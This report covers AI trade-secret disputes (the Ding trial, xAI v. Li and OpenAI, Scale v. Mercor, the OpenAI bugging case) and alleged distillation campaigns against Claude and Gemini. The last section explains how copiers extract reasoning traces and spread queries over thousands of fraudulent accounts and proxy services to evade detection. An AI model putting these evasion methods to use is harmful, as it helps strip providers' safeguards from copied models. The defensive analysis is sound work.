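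He then founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology with Rongshu's chief executive, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) describes. Zhisuan proposed to build its own cluster management system. Ding applied on its behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, and in November 2023 signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. A document he sent to the company's chat group mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about Rongshu or Zhisuan.

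### How Google found out

On December 2, 2023, while Ding was in China, he uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told a company investigator on December 8 that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave Google. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted all non-public Google information, but the much larger collection in his first account was still there.

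After signing the statement, Ding downloaded that collection to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26. On December 14 he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

Google learned about the Beijing pitch on December 29. It suspended Ding's network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his history. Security staff also found footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on three days when Ding was in China. That employee, a former intern of Ding's, had agreed to make it look as if Ding was at the office. Google's systems raise an alert when someone logs in from one place and badges in at another, but prosecutors mentioned no such alert.

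Google accepted Ding's explanation and did not check his history until three weeks later. A search on December 8 would very probably have found the earlier uploads before he copied the files to his own computer. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

### Two crimes, one set of documents

American law distinguishes two crimes by who stands to benefit. Theft of trade secrets means taking them for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner, knowing that this will injure the owner. Economic espionage means taking them while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agent or "instrumentality". Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that an instrumentality can be any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Theft carries up to 10 years in prison per count, and economic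 espionage up to 15.

In March 2024, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they raised the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets. Ding argued that espionage required a foreign government to have sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments in June 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The benefit to the foreign government did not have to be economic, and could be reputational, strategic or tactical.

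At trial, the defence mainly argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because the law protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, and that some had no confidentiality notice, while a picture of a cartoon was marked confidential. They said that Google had already published some of the technology in patents, and that the rest had little value without the billions Google spends on infrastructure. They also said Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

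Prosecutors answered the last point by saying that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors in China asked for more technical detail. The law also required them to show only that he took the secrets with the necessary intent, not that anyone had used them. On January 29, 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all seven theft counts and all seven espionage counts.

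### Why the espionage verdicts fell

Prosecutors had to show that Ding had the necessary intent when he stole the files. They had tied the charges to the uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies dated from the autumn of 2023. They argued that a jury could infer that Ding had planned the state partnerships from the start, and that his December 2023 download was another instance of the same crime. Chhabria called the inference "too great a leap" at a hearing described in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. He also doubted that moving already stolen files to another device was a new theft, and later said that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as one.

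On June 29 he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

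Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort", according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report.

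By comparison, a Los Angeles court sentenced another engineer, Chenguang Gong, to 46 months in prison for one count of trade-secret theft after he transferred more than 3,600 files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The files described military sensors that detect missile launches, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Ambition, investors and the state

The evidence of personal ambition is strong. Ding was a mid-level engineer, but a slide at his Beijing pitch presented him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of tens of thousands of processors, The Wire China reports. *Google Worker In IP Theft Trial Impersonated Exec, Jury Hears* (Eslinger, 2026) reports an FBI agent's testimony that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a reference. The documents would have helped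 him keep up the pretence of expertise by giving him answers to technical questions beyond his own work.

The evidence that Ding meant to serve the Chinese state comes mostly from documents he wrote to win funding. His talent-programme application promised to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure, and his investor presentation cited national AI policy. Talent programmes offer researchers abroad salaries, funds and other rewards for bringing their knowledge to China, so applicants have an incentive to stress the national interest. Prosecutors also had evidence that he wanted to work with two state-controlled entities on a supercomputer and custom chips. Chhabria concluded that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).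 He found no indication that Ding's colleagues had government ties or that Ding meant to hand secrets to officials. This evidence suggests that Ding saw the state as a prospective customer and funder.

American officials have attributed different motives to Ding for the same copying. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice said he was working to "enrich himself and two companies". After the verdict, an FBI official said he had stolen "on behalf of China's government". In April 2025 the judge said he could not shake the feeling that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

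It is unclear how much investor money Zhisuan received. On October 19, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked firms, saying that MiraclePlus had provided seed capital in exchange for a stake, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan. Ding signed the agreement only about five weeks before Google cut off his access, so the deal may have collapsed before Zhisuan received any money.

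## Disputed insider cases at xAI, Scale AI and OpenAI

Prosecutors could show whom Ding meant to help by copying files because he had founded the company himself. When an employee leaves for an established rival, the rival may have requested the secrets, accepted them unrequested, or known nothing about them. These cases look much the same from outside because in each one an employee copied files and then changed jobs.

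### Xuechen Li's last week at xAI

Xuechen Li joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train Grok, its main model, and had access to all of the company's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed against him that August, alleges that on July 25 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files first, and deleted his browser history and system logs. On the same day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares.

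Li resigned on July 28 to join OpenAI. On August 1, his last day, he signed xAI's standard certificate confirming that he had returned all company documents. xAI says that, with his lawyer present each time, he admitted in a handwritten document that he had taken the files and admitted in meetings that he had tried to hide it. If so, there is little doubt that he took them, and the dispute is about whom he took them for.

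The dates don't settle whether Li copied the files for OpenAI. OpenAI says it made its offer on July 28, three days after the copying, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. But xAI says Li took the files while he was negotiating the job, so an understanding could have come before the written offer. He could also have wanted the files as a reference for his own later work.

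Li could answer the question but has good reason not to. According to his own court filings, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and he learned that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. He then invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to give evidence against oneself. Judge Rita Lin ruled that he had to appear for questioning but could decline to answer individual questions.

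### What a plaintiff has to prove

xAI sued under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which requires a plaintiff to show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* adds that the information must be valuable because it is not generally known. Model weights and unpublished training methods easily qualify.

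The third requirement applies to each defendant separately. Li could meet it by copying the files, whatever he did with them afterwards. OpenAI would meet it only if it had received or used the secrets, or encouraged Li to take them. An employer can also be liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs, but only once they have started work.

Hiring someone who knows a rival's secrets is therefore not misappropriation. Some American courts accept the theory of inevitable disclosure, which holds that someone who takes a very similar job will inevitably use what they know. California's courts reject it. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeals court reasoned that the theory would turn a promise of confidentiality into a ban on working for competitors, which California law does not allow. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), another court held that possessing a trade secret without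 using it is not misappropriation.

If an engineer leaves with a folder of her old employer's designs on a home computer and never opens it at her new job, the old employer may well have a claim against her for taking it. It has no claim against the new employer, even if her new work covers the same subject. Criminal law is stricter on the person who takes the files, and prosecutors in Ding's case did not have to show that anyone had used them. But it does little to help a company pursue a competitor that had no involvement with the files.

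### Why xAI's case against OpenAI failed

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, four weeks after it sued Li. It said that eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. An engineer named Jimmy Fraiture had allegedly copied source code to his own device before leaving, and a senior finance executive had allegedly taken plans for expanding data centres. Li and Fraiture had both been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

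OpenAI answered that Li had sent the code to his personal cloud storage and never to OpenAI, and that Fraiture had deleted his copies before he started. xAI had described a storage link from the recruiter as a way to collect stolen code, but OpenAI produced screenshots showing that the link led to a packet about employee benefits.

Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026). She refused xAI's request for six months to investigate, saying it should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

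xAI filed a new version in March that concentrated on how OpenAI had recruited Li. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed it on June 15. She found that xAI was presenting routine parts of hiring, such as asking about past projects, as attempts to induce theft. If such questions were enough, she reasoned, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked candidates about their earlier work. She allowed no further version, because continuing would be "futile", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

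xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. On September 2, 2025, the court had temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. OpenAI withdrew its offer, so Li never started work there, and xAI could not argue that he had used its secrets on OpenAI's behalf. One version of the complaint had alleged that Li opened his personal accounts from OpenAI's network during his induction, which is hard to reconcile with a job that he never began.

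The dismissals do not establish that OpenAI was innocent. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. OpenAI did not have to hand over internal messages or source code, because xAI did not get far enough to demand them. A company in xAI's position needs evidence from inside its rival before it can demand the rival's internal records.

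Earlier plaintiffs got around this by pointing to evidence visible from outside. Autodesk, which makes design software, showed that a competitor's program had the same odd bugs as its own. In 2019 the self-driving car company WeRide won an early court order against a rival it accused of using its stolen code. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the rival's driving abilities in the ten weeks since a former WeRide executive had left. The rival had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof, where WeRide's code needed it to be.

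AI companies rarely leave such clues. They release better models every few months, so a sudden improvement proves little. Beck Reed Riden's commentary also cites the opacity of the models, which their makers admit they do not fully understand. That is only part of the explanation, because the code that trains a model is ordinary text, and an expert with access to both companies' files could compare them. Opacity is a bigger obstacle when an engineer remembers a training method and writes new code for it, because the finished model may contain no recognisable trace of where the idea came from.

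Both companies also had reasons to litigate that had little to do with the files. Musk helped found OpenAI and now competes with it. In its answer to the suit, OpenAI accused him of using the case to distract from his own company's failures. It also asked the court to find that the suit was brought in bad faith, which would allow it to recover its lawyers' fees. Courts seldom grant such requests, because a weak claim does not by itself prove an improper motive.

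### Scale AI's customer documents

In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor, which also sells training data to AI developers, and Eugene Ling, a former Scale sales employee. Scale alleged that Ling had taken more than 100 confidential documents about its customers and had tried to win one of its largest customers for Mercor while still working at Scale. Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said that Ling had old documents in a personal Google Drive, but that Mercor had never accessed them, had no interest in Scale's secrets and had offered to have Ling destroy the files.

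Scale's claims are easier to prove than xAI's in two respects. Ling went to work for Mercor, so Scale can argue that he was acting for his new employer when he approached customers. The use of sales information is also visible to customers, who can say who contacted them and what they were offered. A pitch that matched a confidential plan point by point would be good evidence of use.

Mercor's defence is still plausible, because salespeople often keep old files without planning to use them. Records of when the documents were last opened, and from which account, would be better evidence than the number of documents Ling kept. Scale also had a commercial reason to sue a competitor that was hiring its staff, so the lawsuit is weak evidence that the theft helped Mercor.

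### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI's case began on September 30, 2026, when its security staff searched an executive conference room in San Francisco and found a recording device behind a television. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into one of the television's USB ports. Federal investigators believe someone had put it there about two days earlier, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*.

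The accused is Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the evidence in the criminal complaint. Cameras elsewhere in the building recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera inside the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. Staff also found a second recording device, along with his wallet and identification, in a bag he had left in another room.

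According to prosecutors, he had asked an internal productivity tool about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. Someone had also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about recording continuously, listening remotely and encrypting storage cards. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to identify the device and who had planted it.

Federal agents arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The company said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover conversations, which are what a microphone picks up. Executives in such a room discuss research plans, prices and partnerships, so a listener could learn a good deal about a company's direction without touching its files.

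The only charge is intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. According to *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026), no document released by mid-October alleged a motive or named a competitor or foreign government behind Alfozan, and the device's contents were encrypted. The National Security Division's counterintelligence section was nonetheless helping with the case.

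In an October 18 filing arguing against his release on bail, prosecutors said an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that, according to the filing, he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both.

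Alfozan had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and his wife and baby left the country the day after his arrest. Prosecutors said a Saudi military official had booked their flight. The defence replied that the official was a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife had left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal. His lawyers also said he had a US citizenship interview on November 6. He pleaded not guilty that day.

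The strongest evidence so far came in a November 23 filing, in which prosecutors said they had found more than 160 hours of audio on his laptop, including dozens of OpenAI meetings from three weeks in September and at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government. These details come from Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report on the Financial Times' coverage. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* adds that he allegedly made AI transcripts, sorted them by date, renamed them by content, uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and photographed a confidential partnership document.

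A device installed on September 28 and found on September 30 could have recorded 48 hours at most. If the 160-hour figure is right, Alfozan must have recorded earlier or with other equipment. The transcripts also fit poorly with his lawyers' description of him as an overly curious tinkerer, since someone testing a gadget has little need to transcribe the recordings and label them by content.

The archive does not show who was meant to read it, however. According to the filings, Alfozan used OpenAI's Codex tool to look for details of the company's meetings with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He was in contact with the minister, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. A person gathering intelligence for the ministry would have searched for those meetings, but so would an ambitious engineer who wanted to make himself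 useful to both sides or prepare for a job in Riyadh.

Shortly before the bail hearing, prosecutors acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or a foreign agent. At the hearing on November 24, one of them said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Possessing a secret does not prove that he stole it for someone, and the government was still far from proving that he was acting for anyone. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Judge Alex Tse said, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

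Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. To win on the present charge, prosecutors must prove the secret recording but do not have to identify a client. They have said more serious charges may follow. A charge of economic espionage would require evidence of intent, which was very hard to establish in Ding's case.

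### Recruiting insiders and borrowing their access

Governments have recruited employees of American technology companies before. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* describes how Twitter employees allegedly looked up users' private information and gave it to Saudi officials. A jury found one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty in 2022. The other, Ali Alzabarah, left the country before prosecutors could charge him, and the government cited his departure when it argued that Alfozan might flee.

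The messages in Alfozan's case show that recruiting a spy can look much like recruiting an engineer. The Saudi royal wrote that his country needed Alfozan more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", meaning that he agreed. A legitimate employer could have sent the same message. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to find a request for information or a payment tied to what he supplied.

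Criminal gangs recruit insiders more openly. In 2022 Lapsus$, the name later attached to the Mercor extortion, advertised on Telegram for employees of telecoms, software and gaming companies willing to give it remote access to their employers' networks. It said it wanted access, not data. AI companies are obvious targets for the same offer, but none of the insider cases at xAI, Scale AI or OpenAI involves a gang, and there is much less evidence that gangs buy access from AI laboratories' staff than that they steal logins.

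Outsiders can also get in through contractors, who often have real accounts but work on equipment and in offices that the laboratory does not control. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. When a contractor shares a login, the outsider's activity appears in the laboratory's records as authorised work. The laboratory is most likely to notice a change in behaviour, such as the account being active in two places at once or requesting things that the contract does not cover.

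Motive is also harder to infer from borrowed access than from stolen files. The borrower may be a competitor, a reseller or someone curious about an unreleased model, and the contractor may not know which. A laboratory that discovers that an account was shared should therefore find out what the account did before concluding who used it.

### What tighter controls cost

xAI's filings list many protections, including background checks, security training with a test at the end, encrypted laptops, limits on sending data outside and monitoring for unusual downloads. According to xAI, Li still uploaded the entire source code of Grok to personal accounts. The list needs careful reading, because a company that sues over trade secrets has to show that it took reasonable measures, and a long list helps. It is better evidence of xAI's policies than of how well they worked.

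Blocking uploads to personal accounts would have stopped the method that xAI describes, with fairly little inconvenience to staff. Restricting each engineer to part of the code would have limited what Li could take even if an upload succeeded. That restriction would hinder staff more, especially in a company of 20 engineers, where one person may need to trace a fault from the data through training to the finished product.

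Contracts put much of the burden on employees and do little to physically prevent theft. xAI's agreement requires departing staff to give the company access to their personal systems on request, to check that they have deleted its information. Li signed it and allegedly kept the files. An honest employee who once read a work document at home has to open a private computer to a former employer, but a thief can hide files in an account the company does not know about.

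OpenAI's case suggests safeguards that burden staff less. A routine search found the device within about two days of its alleged installation, and a camera in one sensitive room identified a suspect without closer monitoring of other staff. The company's internal AI tools were a weaker point, if prosecutors are right that Alfozan used them to look up meetings he had no part in. An assistant that can search calendars and chat messages across the company should show each employee only what that employee could already open. This would hinder researchers little, though keeping permissions accurate across a large company takes continual work.

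Secrecy harms outside researchers more. In its amended complaint, xAI claims Grok's "proprietary safety tuning protocols" and training methods as trade secrets. A company can reasonably want to protect a technique it paid to develop, but outsiders cannot check or improve safety methods they cannot see. Publishing a method ends its trade secret protection, so a company that expects to sue over its research has a reason to publish less of it.

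Lawsuits can also discourage people from changing jobs, even in a state that protects their right to do so. OpenAI called xAI's request for more time an attempt to "bully" former employees, and asked the court to remove the names of people xAI did not accuse of taking anything. The risk is greater for foreign staff. xAI states in its complaint against Li that he is a Chinese national with a Chinese passport, although none of its four legal claims depends on his nationality.

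## Competitors who copy a model through its own interface

A competitor can also gain the abilities of a rival's model without recruiting any of the rival's staff, by asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, though security teams often call it model extraction when the owner objects.

Frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The accusations of 2026 are that companies did this to other developers' models, usually through false accounts.

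### From a list of prompts to a trained student

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The copier first collects prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as fixing bugs in large programs. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, describes this as often the hardest part, especially when a task needs a working software environment around it. The copier then sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones. Finally, it trains the student to make the saved answers more likely:

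maximise over θ: Σ log P(y | x; θ)

Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer to it, and θ is the student's weights. P(y | x; θ) is the probability that a student with those weights outputs exactly y when given x. Σ sums over all the saved pairs of prompts and answers. The logarithm, log, rises whenever the probability rises, and it turns the probability of a long answer, which is a product of token probabilities, into a sum that is easier to work with. Training changes θ in small steps that increase the total.

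Suppose a prompt asks for the speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in three hours, and the teacher model writes "180 divided by 3 is 60". The student model trains on each token, so it learns to divide as well as to write "60". If the saved answer contains only "60", the student isn't shown how to find it. Copiers therefore want reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Providers usually hide this working or show customers only a summary.

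In the original 2015 version of distillation, the student model learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, not only the token it chose. Outsiders now have little access to these probabilities, so copiers mostly have to work from the text alone. According to *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), OpenAI is the only laboratory that still returns token probabilities for its newest models. Google stopped after Gemini 2.5, and Anthropic's interface never offered them.

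### What the student learns

A small model can learn a good deal from text alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The table gives the share of problems the model solved after different kinds of training.

| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
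|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on the teacher's reasoning greatly improved the student's scores on the school problems. On the competition problems, it added one to five percentage points over training on final answers alone. A bigger student would probably learn more, but the result suggests that copied reasoning helps much less with hard problems than with easy ones. The student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from full traces, but the summaries still helped, so a provider that shows only summaries reduces copying but doesn't stop it.

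The copier does not get the teacher's weights, its training data, or the chips, software and staff used to build it. The student model has its own weights, and the copier needs a capable model to start from. The documents that Linwei Ding took described how Google runs its data centres, which questioning Gemini would not reveal.

Copied models also become less reliable over long tasks. After a small mistake, the student model can end up in a situation that none of the saved answers covers, and it then makes more mistakes. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a paper on how investors respond to new Chinese models, points out that distillation can still bring a model close to the original on benchmarks. Benchmark rankings can therefore overstate how well a copy handles long tasks.

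Anthropic adds that its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the copy. That is plausible, because the copy learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals, and a competitor has little reason to collect them.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses a simplified economic model to study a small firm that distils a larger rival's AI model. The small firm saves the cost of obtaining data and can offer similar abilities at a lower price. The larger firm can sometimes respond in a way that drives the copier out of the market, or discourage copying by threatening to distil its own model. The study explains why firms copy but doesn't measure how often they do.

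### From 100,000 prompts to 100 million

On February 12, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google's analysts inferred that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning traces, but it did not name the sender.

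That campaign was small. Lambert estimates that a typical set of fine-tuning examples, the kind of training data that distillation produces, contains around a million prompts. Even if every attempt had worked, the sender would have collected about a tenth of that number.

According to Mitchell, the much larger campaigns in Google's September report now occur regularly, and some involve more than 100 million prompts that draw on Gemini's handling of text, images, sound and video. ITmedia, reporting on the same document, mentions one campaign of that size and says the attackers spread their queries over thousands of credentials and fraudulent accounts. Google chose the earlier campaign of 100,000 prompts as an example, while the 100 million figure describes its largest cases, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

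### Seven Chinese companies and 190 million exchanges

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its reply) with Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had written to a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

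Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so this is weaker evidence of MiniMax's purpose than the match with its product plans.

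In September, Anthropic accused seven companies, including the three from February.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
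| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. The two figures cover different periods, though, and not every exchange produced a new training example. Zhipu used much of its traffic to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant for its own AI research.

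Some of Anthropic's allegations concern the companies' own customers. Moonshot allegedly passed requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude without telling anyone, showed customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi allegedly answered its users with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude.

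A company can find good prompts, which Lambert considers the hardest problem, by collecting real requests from its users. The customers lost privacy as a result. According to Anthropic, the relayed material included a Chinese company's internal plans for its main AI programme and working credentials for a Russian government database. Companies that chose a Chinese model to keep such data away from American firms would have particular reason to object.

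Zhipu's behaviour suggests that a model's protections affect whether competitors copy it. Its staff first tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model at the time. They gave up and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's leading model because they judged that those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use.

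### Hiding in a crowd of accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese company has to hide its location to send even one prompt. Most campaigns go through proxy services, known as "transfer stations", which also resell cheap access to ordinary users. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and keys. One service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When a provider bans an account, the service replaces it.

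Spreading requests across many accounts makes each one look harmless. In February's figures, 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, 16 million in total. Moonshot's relay averaged fewer than six requests per account a day, which is what a provider might expect from an occasional user. Alibaba's busiest days are easier to spot, at more than 800 exchanges per account.

Providers therefore look for accounts that behave alike. Many accounts may share a payment method, become active at the same moments, or send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow ability. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI also tell providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Anthropic tries to connect such accounts to an organisation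 before acting, so that it can ban them together, but after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool.

Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This complicates attribution, because one proxy service can carry traffic from several laboratories and from ordinary users. Anthropic does not explain in its report how it divided the exchanges among them, so the counts for each company are less certain than the overall scale.

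A company can also avoid the provider by buying saved conversations. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The provider sees only the original users, who may not know that anyone kept their conversations. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of using a shell company to run a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that the service exists to collect training data. The inference is reasonable, though the service could also exist to make money from reselling.

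Another defence is to make answers less useful to copiers. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and Google uses measures that can reduce what a student model learns. The three agencies go further and recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. If a provider suspects the wrong customer, an honest business gets worse answers and cannot tell why. Providers can also ask suspected copiers to prove their identity, which is more of a nuisance but lets an honest customer clear up the mistake.

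Whether a defence works can depend on the attacker's resources. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) proposes describing an attacker by the number of requests it can make and the number of different prompts it has. A defence that stops a researcher with 10,000 requests may do nothing against a company with 100 million.

### What the accused and their government reply

In an advisory published on September 8, 2026, the three agencies named the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and said that distillation formed "the core" of these companies' strategy. They added that the distillation was "likely" happening with the Chinese government's awareness. This is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered it, and the companies could still be copying for ordinary commercial reasons.

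The Chinese government answered the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to refrain from unfounded accusations and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the reporter's questions. The commerce ministry called the charges groundless but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

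The ministry defends the practice in its second argument, which does little to show that the companies did not engage in it. Neither ministry addressed the accounts, the payment cards or the relayed customer requests.

The advisory's dates don't fit its list of models. It says that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release in January. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but only after the period the advisory gives.

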